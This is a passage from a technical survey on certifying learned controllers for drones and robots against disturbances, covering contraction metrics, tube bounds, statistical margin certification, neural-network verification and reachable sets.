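The direction of the disturbance matters in three dimensions too. In *Certified Zonotopic Reachability Analysis for Trajectory Tracking on Lie Groups*, Huang, Xie and colleagues (2026; a different Huang from the author of the wind study) keep a separate bound for each axis of the disturbance. They track the possible errors with zonotopes, many-sided shapes built by adding line segments. The comparison method replaces the separate bounds with one ball and uses one ellipsoid for the whole flight. Under larger disturbances, with the same feedback gain, that method found no valid ellipsoid, while the zonotope tubes remained valid.

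### Whether the motors can deliver

The table assumes that the drone can produce any acceleration the feedback commands. A four-rotor drone accelerates sideways only by tilting its thrust. To hold still against a disturbance of 8 m/s², it must tilt by arctan(8/9.81), about 39 degrees, and raise its thrust to 1.29 times the hover value so that the vertical component still supports its weight. The racing drone needs to tilt only 3 degrees against its 0.5 m/s² disturbance.

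A changing wind requires a larger command than a steady one. In the example loop, the worst sequence of pushes drives the command to 1.27 times d̄. For the 27 g drone, this is 10.2 m/s², which takes 46 degrees of tilt and 1.44 times hover thrust. Its motors can deliver 2.25 times hover thrust, so the drone seems to have plenty of thrust in reserve.

A thrust calculation can rule out a value of d̄, but Huang's tests suggest that passing it does not show that the drone can cope. Huang lists a top speed of 8.3 m/s for this drone, so hovering in an 8 m/s wind means flying at almost that speed. By the same calculation, a 12 m/s wind requires only 1.58 times hover thrust, yet every controller failed in it. The 2-metre tube for the 27 g drone would need measurements at high air speed before anyone relied on it. By contrast, none of the racing drone's learned policies reached the thrust limit in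 any of 6,750 test flights.

### Learning the bound from flight data

An engineer can also measure the disturbance d at every instant by subtracting gravity and the nominal thrust from the logged acceleration. These measurements include effects that a drag formula leaves out, but it is difficult to derive a bound on future disturbances from them.

Huang and colleagues flew a Crazyflie, a palm-sized drone, ten times and took the largest disturbance on each axis as the bound. Eight more flights stayed within it, and the tube contained the attitude error in all 14,099 measured frames. The eight flights are weaker evidence for the bound than they appear, because if all 18 flights took place under the same conditions, the largest disturbance on a given axis would fall among the first ten 56% of the time by chance alone. By the same reasoning, the next flight after the first ten has up to a 1 in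 11 chance of exceeding their maximum on a given axis, and the chance of exceeding it on at least one axis could be higher.

Other methods update the bound in flight. *Neural Barriers* (2026) describes a 38 g drone in a fan wind of 7.62 m/s. Its controller uses conformal prediction, which takes the sizes of recent prediction errors and sets a bound that should hold with a chosen probability, here 90%. The controller updates the bound ten times a second, using about one second of data. The bound follows the wind closely, but it cannot account for a gust unlike anything in the last second. Cherenson and Panagou (2026) use a related method in *Staggered Integral Online Conformal Prediction for Safe Dynamics Adaptation* to widen and narrow the tube of a simulated drone. Their guarantee holds over the long run, so it allows a cluster of failures during one storm if there is enough quiet time before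 and after.

Trakas, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann (2026) want to limit the risk at every step in *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values*. Their controller uses a function h that is positive or zero wherever the robot is safe. At each step a model predicts the next value of h, and the loss is the amount by which the true value falls short of the prediction. The controller allows for a loss of up to c, the robustness margin. For a tube, an engineer could run the same test with the measured size of d as the loss and a candidate d̄ as the margin.

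The test measures evidence against the hypothesis that c is too small, meaning that the loss exceeds c with a probability of at least 10% at every step. It tracks this evidence with a running number E, which starts at 1. Each step without an exceedance multiplies E by 1.05, and each exceedance multiplies it by 0.55. If the true probability is exactly 10%, the average factor is 0.9 × 1.05 + 0.1 × 0.55 = 1, so E does not grow on average. If the probability is higher, E tends to shrink. So if the hypothesis is true, the chance that E ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, by Ville's inequality. The test certifies c when E reaches 20, which takes 62 steps if there are no exceedances. Each exceedance adds about 13 steps.

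E is an e-value, a measure of evidence that stays valid no matter when the engineer stops, so the engineer can check E after every step and stop as soon as it reaches 20. With an ordinary significance test, checking repeatedly and stopping at the first good result would raise the error rate.

The guarantee rests on two assumptions. Trakas and colleagues first assume a fallback margin that is already known to be safe, which the controller uses until the test certifies a smaller one. The method can therefore tighten an existing bound but cannot supply the first one. They also assume a limit on how fast the risk can change, because a certificate shows only that the risk was low at some moment during the test, and the wind may have risen since. The controller uses a certified margin only while the possible increase in risk since then fits within a reserve.

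In 200 simulated runs of a ground robot through a maze, with a permitted risk of 30% per step, the best version cut the average margin to 52% of the fallback and mission time from 54.4 to 51.3 seconds. The risk never rose above 30%. A conformal rule adapted from Cherenson and Panagou achieved nearly the same margin and time, but its risk exceeded 30% at some point in 65.5% of the runs.

A tube needs a per-step risk far below 30%, because the bound must hold at every step of the flight. At 30 steps a second, a ten-minute flight has 18,000 steps. To keep the chance of any exceedance below about 1%, the risk per step must be below roughly 1 in 1.8 million. Even with the fastest permitted update, certifying that at the same 1-in-20 error level takes about 5.4 million steps without an exceedance, or 50 hours of flight. Flight data can quickly show that a bound is usually large enough, but showing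 that it almost never fails takes a great deal of data or physical knowledge of the wind.

### When the wind exceeds the bound

Wind that exceeds the assumed bound does not make the drone unstable at once. The contraction argument uses the disturbance at each instant, so a stronger push raises the error limit, which falls again once the push weakens. Suppose the push on the racing drone doubles to 1 m/s² for 0.2 seconds. In the example loop, this adds at most 0.018 m to the 0.125 m error limit, and less than a millimetre of that increase remains about three seconds later. If the stronger wind persists, the limit rises to 0.25 m, the value for d̄ = 1.

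This holds only while the drone stays inside the certified region and its motors stay within their limits.

The guarantee of avoiding obstacles can fail much sooner. If the planner left exactly 0.125 m of clearance, any larger error may cause a collision, even though the drone would have returned to its path. Schitz and colleagues therefore recommend monitoring the tilt error, the thrust and the remaining disturbance in flight, to check that the values used to derive d̄ still hold. A monitor can detect that a gust exceeds the bound only after the gust has begun to act, so the planner should leave some room outside the tube. With 5 cm of extra clearance, the racing drone can withstand a doubled push for a little over half a second before the proof can no longer rule out a collision.

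## Training a controller and its certificate without disturbances

Training determines the factor √(m̄/m̲)/λ, which multiplies the disturbance bound d̄ to give the width of the tube. Engineers usually represent the policy and the metric as neural networks and train them together, because an arbitrary policy may have no usable metric.

### Learning a policy and a metric together

Sun and colleagues set out in 2020 the procedure that most later work adapts. Their policy receives the state x, the planned state x* and the planned command u*, and issues

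u = u* + w₂ tanh(w₁(x − x*)),

where small networks compute the matrices w₁ and w₂. On the path, x − x* is zero, so the policy issues exactly u* whatever its weights are. The metric network outputs a matrix C(x), from which the designer forms W = CᵀC + 0.1·I and M = W⁻¹. The eigenvalues of W cannot fall below 0.1, so those of M cannot exceed 10.

Training repeats the following steps.

1. Draw x, x* and u* at random from fixed ranges.
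2. Compute the command u, the rate of change ẋ and the closed-loop Jacobian A = ∂f/∂x + Σuᵢ∂bᵢ/∂x + B·∂u/∂x, where bᵢ is the i-th column of B. Automatic differentiation supplies the derivative of the policy.
3. Compute Ṁ = Σ(∂M/∂xᵢ)ẋᵢ and form S = Ṁ + MA + AᵀM + 2λM. The contraction inequality holds at this sample if pᵀSp ≤ 0 in every direction p.
4. Try random directions p of unit length, and add to the loss wherever pᵀSp is positive.
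5. Penalise eigenvalues of W above 10, which keeps those of M above 0.1.
6. Adjust the weights of both networks to reduce the average loss.

The inequality concerns one state at one instant, so the procedure needs no simulated runs. Sun and colleagues used 130,000 samples and went through them 20 times. No step includes the disturbance d.

With this loss alone, training failed, and the inequality held at only about 1% of the samples. The policy and the metric are multiplied together in S, so learning a good metric requires a stabilising policy, and learning such a policy requires a good metric. To fix this, Sun and colleagues added two penalties that involve only the metric. One requires errors to shrink in the directions that the motors cannot influence directly, and the other makes that requirement independent of the command. With both penalties, the inequality held at nearly 100% of the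 samples.

They tested nine simulated systems, from a pendulum to a ten-state quadrotor. For each run they divided the tracking error by its starting value and took the area under the resulting curve. The table gives the 95th percentile of this area over the runs, so lower is better.

| System | Sun and colleagues | Sum-of-squares metric | Predictive control | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
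| Planar drone | 0.659 | 0.975 | 0.892 | 0.735 |
| Quadrotor (9 states) | 0.772 | 1.103 | 0.977 | 1.416 |
| Drone near the ground | 0.588 | not applicable | 0.713 | 0.793 |
| Segway | 0.704 | not applicable | failed | 1.408 |

The sum-of-squares method finds a metric by optimising polynomials, so it cannot handle the drone near the ground, whose model contains a neural network. It also must compute a shortest curve in the metric for every command, which took 12.6 milliseconds on the quadrotor, compared with 0.4 for the learned policy. The learned metric brought little benefit on simple systems. For a car, ordinary reinforcement learning scored 0.275 and the new method scored 0.290.

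These runs contained no disturbance. Sun and colleagues also plotted runs of a car and a quadrotor under random pushes, in which the errors stayed bounded, but did not report the widths of the tubes. Under their settings, if M uses its whole permitted range from 0.1 to 10, √(m̄/m̲) is 10, and with λ = 0.5 the final error can reach 20d̄. They trained the planar drone only for speeds of up to 1 m/s along its thrust axis. For a path at zero speed, a tube of 20d̄ fits inside that range only if d̄ is at most 0.05 m/s², a tenth of the disturbance that an 8 m/s wind causes on the racing drone. The trained metric may be better conditioned than its limits require, so an engineer should measure m̲ and m̄ after training.

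### Making the tube part of the objective

Sharma, Zhao and Hovakimyan (2024), in *Learning Tube-Certified Control using Robust Contraction Metrics*, put the disturbance into the inequality and had training minimise the size of the tube. The designer first chooses which quantities z should stay close to plan, for example only the position. For two neighbouring motions, let V = δxᵀMδx be the squared distance between them, and let δw and δz be the differences in their disturbances and in z. In the notation used so far, the two conditions are

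dV/dt ≤ −2λV + μ‖δw‖² and ‖δz‖² ≤ α(2λV + (α − μ)‖δw‖²).

The first condition implies that V settles to at most μ‖δw‖²/2λ, where ‖δw‖ now means its largest value. Substituting this bound into the second condition gives ‖δz‖² ≤ α²‖δw‖². Once any starting error has faded, a disturbance of size at most d̄ can therefore push z at most αd̄ off plan. The ellipse that limited the racing drone's position error to 0.136 m came from an inequality of this kind, with α about 0.27.

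Training adjusts α and μ along with the network weights and adds α to the loss. The training set consists of 130,000 random combinations of x, x*, u* and a disturbance w, with no simulated runs. The disturbance affects training only through the formulas for ẋ and A. Sharma and colleagues simulated disturbed motion only to test the finished controllers.

They compared tubes on the planar drone, a quadrotor, the drone near the ground and a two-link arm. Their tube was much smaller than that of Sun and colleagues, but they show the sizes only in a bar chart, which compares their tube for position alone with the earlier method's tube for the whole state, because that method provides no separate tube for position. Some of the improvement therefore comes from bounding fewer quantities. The smaller tube still made a difference in a planning test with obstacles, where the planar drone had no safe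 route with the earlier tube but reached its goal with the new one.

The new method improved the guaranteed tubes more than it reduced the actual position errors. Over 100 disturbed runs, the quadrotor's average error fell from 0.051 to 0.032. On the other systems, the error fell by 12 to 14%, which is small compared with the variation between runs.

The engineer can also hold the trained networks fixed, choose a new z and minimise α again. Setting z to the motor commands gives a tube for those commands, which a planner can use to check that the feedback keeps them within the motors' limits.

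### Rewarding the policy with the metric

Many commands can satisfy the contraction inequality at a given state, and Sun's loss does not favour those that keep the error small over a whole run. Cho, Tsukamoto and Tran (2026), in *Contraction-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Nonlinear Control with Statistical Robustness*, use the metric to define a reward instead:

R = 1/(1 + (x − x*)ᵀM(x)(x − x*)).

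The reward is 1 on the path and falls towards zero as the error grows. The policy maximises the sum of rewards over a run, with each step's reward counting 0.99 times as much as the one before. The factor of 0.99 is called the discount factor, γ.

Cho and colleagues first fit a neural-network model of the motion to recorded data. They then alternate between two updates. The first improves the metric with Sun's loss, using the learned model and the current policy. The second improves the policy in a simulator with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, while holding the metric fixed so that the reward doesn't change as the policy learns from it.

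The table shows their average tracking error in simulation with 95% confidence intervals. The error measure differs from Sun's, so the two tables are not comparable. The PPO row uses the same reward with ordinary distance in place of M. The last two rows use a model fitted to 10,000 samples near typical paths, instead of 100,000 spread over the whole region.

| Method | Car | Planar drone | Drone near the ground | Quadrotor |
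|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contraction-aware | 1.07 ± 0.05 | 7.49 ± 0.84 | 2.47 ± 0.42 | 5.55 ± 1.36 |
| Sun and colleagues | 1.06 ± 0.07 | 29.6 ± 6.4 | 2.63 ± 0.44 | 6.97 ± 1.72 |
| PPO | 1.56 ± 0.18 | 12.7 ± 3.8 | 2.64 ± 0.48 | 5.84 ± 1.13 |
| Contraction-aware, narrow data | 1.47 ± 0.11 | 7.87 ± 1.14 | 2.53 ± 0.83 | 5.75 ± 1.54 |
| Sun and colleagues, narrow data | 10.8 ± 1.8 | 33.2 ± 12.9 | 3.88 ± 1.13 | 5.96 ± 1.63 |

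The comparison with PPO isolates the effect of the metric, which clearly reduced the error for the car and the planar drone. For the other two systems, the intervals overlap heavily. The comparison with Sun's method is less even because the contraction-aware policy trained in a simulator with the true equations of motion, while Sun's policy learned only from the fitted model. The simulator may account for much of the contraction-aware policy's advantage with narrow data.

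Cho and colleagues then ran tests on three real robots: a small wheeled robot (TurtleBot3), a flapping-wing drone and a six-legged walker (Jethexa) with 23 state variables. For each robot they recorded 26 paths, used 25 for training and validation, and tested the robot from five starts on the remaining path. They did not randomise the simulator's physical parameters, so training did not cover the modelling errors that arose on the real robots. The wheeled robot drove at about 82% of the commanded speed and turned at 68% of the commanded rate, and they used a model with these two corrections as its simulator.

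The contraction-aware policy tracked best on all three robots. Sun's method failed to follow the path on the wheeled robot and diverged in several runs on the walker. On the flapping drone, both Sun's method and PPO left the safe area early. The tests were small, with five starts on one path per robot, and none applied a wind or push of known size.

The theorems are weaker than these results might suggest. They all assume that a contracting policy exists. Theorem 1 proves that an exactly optimal policy converges to the path without disturbances, but training finds only an approximately optimal policy. The theorem also gives no convergence rate from which to compute a tube.

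Theorem 2 gives an exponential rate if γ is below e^(2λ̃Δt) − 1, where Δt is the time between commands and λ̃ is smaller than λ. With their λ of 0.5 and the wheeled robot's ten commands a second, the limit is below 0.11. They trained with γ = 0.99, so the theorem does not cover their policies. Training within the limit would give almost no weight to anything after the next command.

Theorem 3 concerns errors in the learned model. It bounds a quantity found by taking the square root of the sum of κ squared tracking errors and dividing that root by κ, as κ goes to infinity. If the tracking error always equals E, this quantity is E/√κ, which goes to zero however large E is, so the bound holds even for a robot that stays a kilometre off course. The same assumptions also support a bound on the root-mean-square error, found by dividing by √κ instead, but that bound would still allow brief large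 errors.

To obtain a tube from this method, an engineer has to take the final policy and metric and check the contraction inequality for them.

### Controllers that are stable for any weights

A designer can also restrict the search to policies that cannot destabilise the robot. *Youla-REN* (Wang and Manchester, 2021) starts from a stabilising controller and adds a learned part that reacts only to differences between the sensor readings and a model's predictions.

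A one-variable example shows why this is safe. Take again the robot that tends to fall over, ẋ = x + u + d, and give its controller a learned addition v, so that u = −3x + v. An observer predicts the state by

dx̂/dt = x̂ + u + 3(x − x̂).

Subtracting the two equations shows that the surprise e = x − x̂ obeys ė = −2e + d. The learned command v, which is computed from e, cancels out of this equation, so it cannot affect e and no unstable loop can form. The robot itself obeys ẋ = −2x + v + d. If v is the output of any stable system driven by e, the motion stays bounded.

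The learned part is a recurrent equilibrium network, which is a network with memory. A formula computes its weights from unconstrained parameters and always yields a contracting system, so ordinary gradient descent can change the parameters freely. *Synthesis of Stabilizing Recurrent Equilibrium Network Controllers* (2022) extends guaranteed stability to robots whose models are themselves neural networks.

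Stability for any weights does not guarantee a narrow tube. In the example, a steady push d leaves an error of 0.5d without the learned part. If training produces v = −2e, then e settles at d/2, so v = −d cancels the push and the error disappears. If training produces v = 10e, the error grows to 3d. Both policies are stable, so the designer also has to limit the network's gain. Some of these networks allow this by construction.

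Training without disturbances gives little indication of which of the two will result. With no wind or model errors, observations differ from predictions only because the initial state estimate is wrong, and these differences fade quickly. Wind causes lasting differences that the network never encountered in training.

The cancellation is exact here because the system is linear. *React to Surprises* (Barbara, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that a contracting learned part keeps the closed loop contracting if the robot is linear or if the sensors measure the whole state. If the robot is nonlinear and the sensors measure only part of the state, unknown disturbances can destroy contraction. The response to known inputs still contracts, and the motion stays within a bounded distance when unknown disturbances act. The method also needs a stabilising controller and an observer to start with, which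 may be hard to find for a complicated robot.

### Choosing the rate, the order of training and the model

A higher λ may stretch the metric, and it also makes training harder, as Zinage and colleagues found when they trained a policy and metric in parallel. Sharma and colleagues could train with λ between 0.5 and 2.0, but above that range the algorithm failed to find a stabilising controller. (Their λ is the rate for squared distance, so these values correspond to 0.25 to 1 here.) A sensible procedure is to train at several rates, measure m̲ and m̄ each time, and keep the result with the smallest √(m̄/m̲)/λ. With Sharma's method, the engineer can compare α directly.

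Training the policy and metric together lets the policy change until a metric exists for it. Fitting the metric afterwards is computationally easier, because S is linear in M once the policy is fixed, and it also works for a policy someone else trained. But if the fit fails, the engineer cannot tell whether the policy is not contracting or the metric network is too small.

Sun and colleagues assume a known model. *Tube MPC for Bilinear Koopman Models using Robust Control Contraction Metrics* (2026) instead trains the metric and controller on a learned model, which describes the motion in extra coordinates that a network computes from the state. The inequality then proves contraction only for the model, not for the robot. If the planned path also comes from the model, the engineer can still obtain a tube for the robot by bounding the model's error in ẋ and adding that bound to d̄. The bound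 must hold over the whole region, so a small average error on test data is not enough.

### Signs that training has failed

A low average loss can hide a large violation in a small part of the region. Suppose the inequality fails in a box that spans a fifth of the range of each of ten state variables. The box fills about one ten-millionth of the region, so there is only a 1.3% chance that any of 130,000 random samples lands in it, even though a steady wind could hold the robot there.

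The random directions in step 4 can miss violations too. If S has one eigenvalue of +1 and nine of −1, only about 1.5% of random directions reveal the violation. After training, the engineer should therefore compute the largest eigenvalue of S at many fresh samples, then report the worst value and the share of samples that violate the inequality.

The loss can also fall without any improvement, because dividing M by 1,000 divides every violation by 1,000 but leaves its sign and the ratio m̄/m̲ unchanged. The limits on the eigenvalues prevent this. *Contraction Metric Based Safe Reinforcement Learning Force Control for a Hydraulic Actuator* (2026) fits a metric to a learned model of a hydraulic cylinder and, for the same purpose, penalizes the size of M and eigenvalues close to zero.

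A stretched metric is easier to detect because it satisfies the inequality but yields a tube wider than the free space or the certified region. It may help to penalise large eigenvalues of W more strongly, lower λ, or bound only the quantities that matter.

These failures can occur even when the controller tracks well. Sun and colleagues observed that every simulated run could converge even when the inequality failed at some states, and Sharma and colleagues still found violations at the end of training. In *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*, Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov (2026) put a bound over a whole region into the training loss instead of relying on samples. They trained and verified a ten-state quadrotor controller in under ten minutes.

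## Checking the certificate beyond the sampled states

Even with a training loss of zero, the networks can take any values between the sampled states. For a robot with one state variable, three extra neurons can add a spike to the policy's command that is a thousandth of a unit wide and arbitrarily tall. If no sample lands on the spike, it doesn't change the loss, but the inequality fails on one of its slopes. More samples make such a spike harder to miss, but to rule it out, the engineer needs a limit on how much the networks' outputs can change between samples.

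### A margin at every grid point

Let g(x) be the largest eigenvalue of the matrix S from the training loss, so that the inequality holds wherever g(x) ≤ 0. Suppose an engineer checks a grid of states and finds g ≤ −ε at every grid point. Suppose also that no state in the region is farther than h from a grid point, and that g changes by at most L per unit of distance. Then every state x has a grid point xᵢ near enough that

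g(x) ≤ g(xᵢ) + Lh ≤ −ε + Lh.

If ε exceeds Lh, the inequality holds everywhere in the region.

With one state variable, a few points can be enough. Take the robot that tends to fall over, ẋ = x + u, with the policy u = −4 tanh x. In ordinary distance, contraction at rate 1 requires 1 − 4/cosh²x ≤ −1, so let g(x) = 2 − 4/cosh²x. The slope of g never exceeds 3.1. At x = −0.4 and x = 0.4, g is −1.42, and no state between −0.8 and 0.8 is farther than 0.4 from one of these points. Since 1.42 exceeds 3.1 × 0.4 = 1.24, two evaluations prove the inequality for the whole interval. (It actually holds up to about 0.88.)

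The proof needs a value of L that is valid over the whole region. The steepest change among the samples is not enough, because S may change faster between them. S contains derivatives of the policy and the metric, so L must also account for their second derivatives. Multiplying the bounds for each layer of a network gives a valid L, but it is often so large that the grid has to be very fine.

The number of grid points is the greater obstacle. The table assumes ten points per axis, with each axis scaled to length 1 and the points at the centres of equal cells.

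| State variables | Grid points | Largest distance h |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10² | 0.07 |
| 6 (a planar drone) | 10⁶ | 0.12 |
| 36 (a four-legged robot) | 10³⁶ | 0.30 |

A four-legged robot with twelve joints has 36 state variables: an angle and a speed for each joint, plus twelve for its body's position, orientation and velocities. At a billion checks per second, checking its whole grid would take more than two billion times the age of the universe. The required margin also grows, because a cell's corners are farther from its centre in higher dimensions.

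### Bounding the inequality over whole boxes

A program can instead check the inequality over a whole box of states at once. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) explain in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* how to do this with α,β-CROWN, a program that proves statements about neural networks. The engineer writes the robot's equations, the policy and the certificate as one function. For every nonlinear operation in that function, the program finds linear upper and lower bounds that hold over the box. Combining these gives a linear bound on the whole function, and a linear function over a box takes its largest value at a corner, which is easy to find.

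A controller with two neurons is small enough to check by hand. Each neuron is a ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. For the robot that tends to fall over, let the policy be

u = −3 ReLU(x) + 3 ReLU(−x).

This equals −3x, but the program works with the neurons one at a time. If the policy issues a command every 0.1 seconds, the next state is approximately x + 0.1(x + u), or

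x⁺ = 1.1x − 0.3 ReLU(x) + 0.3 ReLU(−x).

The task is to prove that a robot whose state x is between −1 and 1 is still in that range after one step. The exact next state is x⁺ = 0.8x, so its largest possible value is 0.8.

The simplest method takes the worst case of each term separately, which gives 1.1 + 0 + 0.3 = 1.4. This proves nothing, because it combines x = 1 in the first term with x = −1 in the third. Linear bounds keep the terms connected. On this box, ReLU(x) ≥ αx for any α between 0 and 1, and ReLU(−x) ≤ (1 − x)/2. Substituting both gives

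x⁺ ≤ (0.95 − 0.3α)x + 0.15,

which is largest at x = 1, where it equals 1.1 − 0.3α. With α = 0 the bound is 1.1, still too large, but with α = 1 it is 0.8, the exact value. The program can adjust these slopes, the α in its name, to tighten the bound.

Cutting the box at x = 0 also solves the problem. In each half, one neuron is always active and the other always outputs zero, so the function is linear and the bound is exact. The β in the name refers to additional adjustable numbers, which the program uses when it splits on the sign of a neuron's input instead of on the state.

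For larger controllers, the usual procedure has four stages.

1. The program searches for a counterexample by following gradients from many starting points towards states where the inequality fails. If it finds one, the check is over.
2. Otherwise it bounds the function over the whole box once. This takes about as long as computing a gradient.
3. If the bound is inconclusive, the program cuts the box in two, often across the axis along which the linear bound varies most. It discards every box that passes and cuts the others again. A graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of boxes at the same time.
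4. The program stops when no boxes remain, when it finds a counterexample, or when time runs out. Running out of time gives the result "unknown", which is not evidence for or against the certificate.

Li and colleagues work through small examples. One bounds the next state of a one-state system whose motion depends on a network with two hidden layers of 16 neurons, with a time limit of 30 seconds. Another checks that a Lyapunov function for a two-state system falls by at least 10% per step, for states between −2 and 2 on each axis. The program's default time limit is 360 seconds. They report these limits but not how long the checks took. Harapanahalli and colleagues needed ten minutes for their ten-state quadrotor with a related method, which gives a better idea of real running times.

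To check contraction in continuous time, the program must also bound derivatives, so it adds the steps of the derivative calculation to the function. For systems that move in discrete steps, Li and colleagues give another test, which checks that one step brings two neighbouring states, x and x + δ, closer in the metric. This test avoids derivatives but has twice as many inputs. It also needs a small tolerance near δ = 0, because the distances before and after the step are both zero at δ = 0.

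The number of boxes can still grow exponentially. Cutting every axis of a 36-state region once makes 2³⁶ boxes, or about 69 billion. Computing bounds for each box is therefore practical only if most of the region passes while the boxes are still large. Training can help, because the bounds are differentiable and the designer can add them to the loss. Li and colleagues report that training this way made a planar quadrotor's controller five times faster to verify than one trained on counterexamples.

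### A region that the disturbed robot cannot leave

A robot can leave a box even if the contraction inequality holds at every state inside it. The earlier system, ẋ₁ = −x₁ + 10x₂, ẋ₂ = −x₂, contracts at rate 0.5 in the metric with diagonal entries 0.01 and 1. An engineer might prove this only for the box where both variables are between −1 and 1. A robot that starts at (0, 1) leaves that box almost at once, even without wind, and x₁ reaches 3.7 before falling. If the motion outside the box follows different equations, the robot may never come back.

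The proved region therefore has to fit the certificate. The set where 0.01x₁² + x₂² ≤ 0.01 lies inside the box, and no undisturbed motion leaves it, because the left side always decreases. But x₂ must then start between −0.1 and 0.1. If a disturbance of up to d̄ pushes on x₂, the metric distance from the target can settle as high as d̄/0.5. This distance must not exceed 0.1, the set's radius in the metric, so the proof covers disturbances only up to d̄ = 0.05.

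α,β-CROWN accepts only boxes as input, so Li and colleagues rewrite the condition to suit it. Let V be the Lyapunov function, and let the region be the part of the box where V ≤ ρ. The program treats the disturbance as an extra input and checks, for every state in the region and every permitted d, that the next state is still in the box and that

V(x⁺) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) + ψ(d).

Here κ is the fraction by which V falls at each step without a disturbance, and ψ(d) is the most the disturbance can add to V. If ψ(d) never exceeds κρ, then V(x⁺) ≤ (1 − κ)ρ + κρ = ρ, and the robot cannot leave the region where V ≤ ρ.

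For the two-neuron controller, take V = |x|. One step with a push d gives |x⁺| ≤ 0.8|x| + 0.1|d|, so κ = 0.2 and ψ(d) = 0.1|d|. The region |x| ≤ 1 is safe if 0.1d̄ ≤ 0.2, or d̄ ≤ 2. With d̄ = 2.5, a push can move the robot from 1 to 1.05, where the proof no longer applies. Li and colleagues require a region that the system cannot leave before they apply their contraction test.

### Reachable sets

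A reachable set contains every state the robot could be in at a given time if it starts anywhere in a small box. Computing one does not require a metric or a Lyapunov function. If the sets along a planned motion avoid every obstacle, the robot does too, provided the model is right.

The main difficulty is that errors in the bounds accumulate. For the two-neuron controller, taking the worst case of each term separately enlarges the box by a factor of 1.4 per step, or 29 over ten steps, while the true error shrinks to 0.11 of its starting value. In *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics*, Shen and Chou (2026) reduce this growth by storing each set as a nearly linear function of the starting state plus a small interval for everything else. This records how errors in different variables depend on each other. Their program bounds the policy's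 command with the linear bounds that α,β-CROWN is built on, then moves the set through the equations of motion until the next command. On a quadrotor model, an existing tool that used plain intervals returned infinitely large sets in up to 95% of cases.

Shen and Chou also use the sets in training, and this requires no simulated pushes. They add to the ordinary loss a penalty that grows with the total width of the sets along a run. Training begins with one-step predictions and gradually moves to longer ones, while the starting box shrinks to its intended size.

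Shen and Chou compared this certified training with ordinary training on two tasks, flying a quadrotor and pushing a T-shaped block, with 1,000 random starting boxes. Certified training made the sets much smaller and reduced accuracy only slightly, but they show the improvement only in graphs, without numbers. They do give numbers for how far the quadrotor's sets exceed the spread of densely sampled runs. For the model that predicts motion, the median ratio of volumes was 1.32 at the normal horizon and 1.89 at five times that horizon. For the feedback controller, the ratio rose from 1.86 to 18.6 over the same change in horizon. These ratios leave out sets that became infinite, as 42% of the controller's sets did in the long runs. Splitting the starting box into eight parts along the tilt and heading angles reduced the controller's long-run ratio from 18.6 to 6.2 and the share of infinite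 sets from 42% to 24%.

Shen and Chou's planner computes the sets for many candidate plans and penalises plans whose sets enter an unsafe area. In tests, they applied disturbances of up to 0.05 to planning and 0.015 to low-level control in the pushing task, and up to 0.3 and 0.1 respectively for the quadrotor. All methods did about equally well with small disturbances or none. Under large disturbances, planning with sets and certified models succeeded more often, while ordinary planning with ordinary models became much worse, especially on the quadrotor. They show these success rates in a plot but don't give the numbers. In one failure, the ordinary planner put the pusher too close to the block and knocked the block too far off course to recover.

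The program can handle many state variables. It computed 100 steps in 0.20 seconds for six coupled quadrotors with 72 state variables in total, compared with 0.14 seconds for a single quadrotor. It can do this because it follows motions from only one small starting box. Covering a whole operating region would take many such boxes, and their number would grow exponentially with the number of state variables, as the size of the grid did.

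The sets also cover less than a tube does. They end at the planning horizon, and they describe the learned model, so the engineer has to bound the model's errors separately. The uncertainty in the planning problem is an error in the starting state, so to include steady wind, the engineer would have to enlarge the set at every step by the most that the wind can add.

### Guarantees from random trials

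Random trials avoid the problem of dimension because the bound they give on the failure rate doesn't depend on the number of state variables. If a robot fails with probability p in each run, it completes N independent runs without failure with probability (1 − p)^N. This is below 5% if p is greater than 1 − 0.05^(1/N), which is close to 3/N because ln 20 is about 3. So after N runs without a failure, the engineer can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/N, which is 1% after 300 runs or one in a million after 3 million. The engineer doesn't need L, a metric or even access to the policy's weights.

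The runs must be independent, with new starting states and disturbances drawn from the same distribution each time. Ten flights in one afternoon's wind provide less evidence than ten flights on different days.

In *CORE-RL*, GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026) use this method to test policies that a supplier keeps secret. They count a run as a failure if the robot misses its goal or exceeds a safety limit, so a policy cannot pass by stopping immediately. To show with 90% confidence that the failure rate is at most 5%, they need 45 runs if none fails, 77 if one fails and 306 if ten fail.

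They also tested how well such a result carries over to other conditions. The table gives results for one policy that steers a simulated robot to a goal, with 10,000 runs per row. With 90% confidence, the upper bounds hold simultaneously for all nine noise settings of the same type.

| Noise | Runs that failed | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.9% | 3.3% |
| Gaussian noise on the motors, level 10% | 3.0% | 3.4% |
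| Gaussian noise on the sensors, level 5% | 38.9% | 40.0% |
| Uniform noise on the sensors, level 5% | 25.2% | 26.2% |
| Adversarial changes to the sensor readings, level 6% | 2.9% | 3.3% |

The 3.3% bound is correct without noise, but it does not show that a little sensor noise raises the failure rate to nearly 40%. The last row is surprising because the worst possible disturbance must do at least as much harm as random noise within the same limits. Either the two tests measure the size of a disturbance differently, or the adversarial search missed the most harmful disturbances. In both cases, the last row does not support a claim about every disturbance of that size.

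Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026), in *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, combine random trials with training. They start from a small region around the target, which they certify mathematically for a linear controller and a linear model. They train a neural policy on scenarios from this region, then test it on new random ones. If any scenario fails, they add it to the training set and train again. If none fails, they enlarge the region and repeat. A policy passes once they have 99% confidence that at most 1% of scenarios lead to failure, which by the formula above takes 459 runs in a row without a failure.

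The final regions were 6.14 times larger by volume than the mathematically certified ones for a pole balanced on a cart, and 224 times larger for a quadrotor. Volume ratios exaggerate the gain in high dimensions. Both correspond to axes about 57% longer on average, in the cart's four dimensions and the quadrotor's twelve. The larger regions have a weaker guarantee, but the test still showed differences between policies that the training curves did not. Four kinds of reinforcement learning policy had all converged in training, yet they broke safety limits in 5% to 48% of scenarios on the quadrotor's original region.

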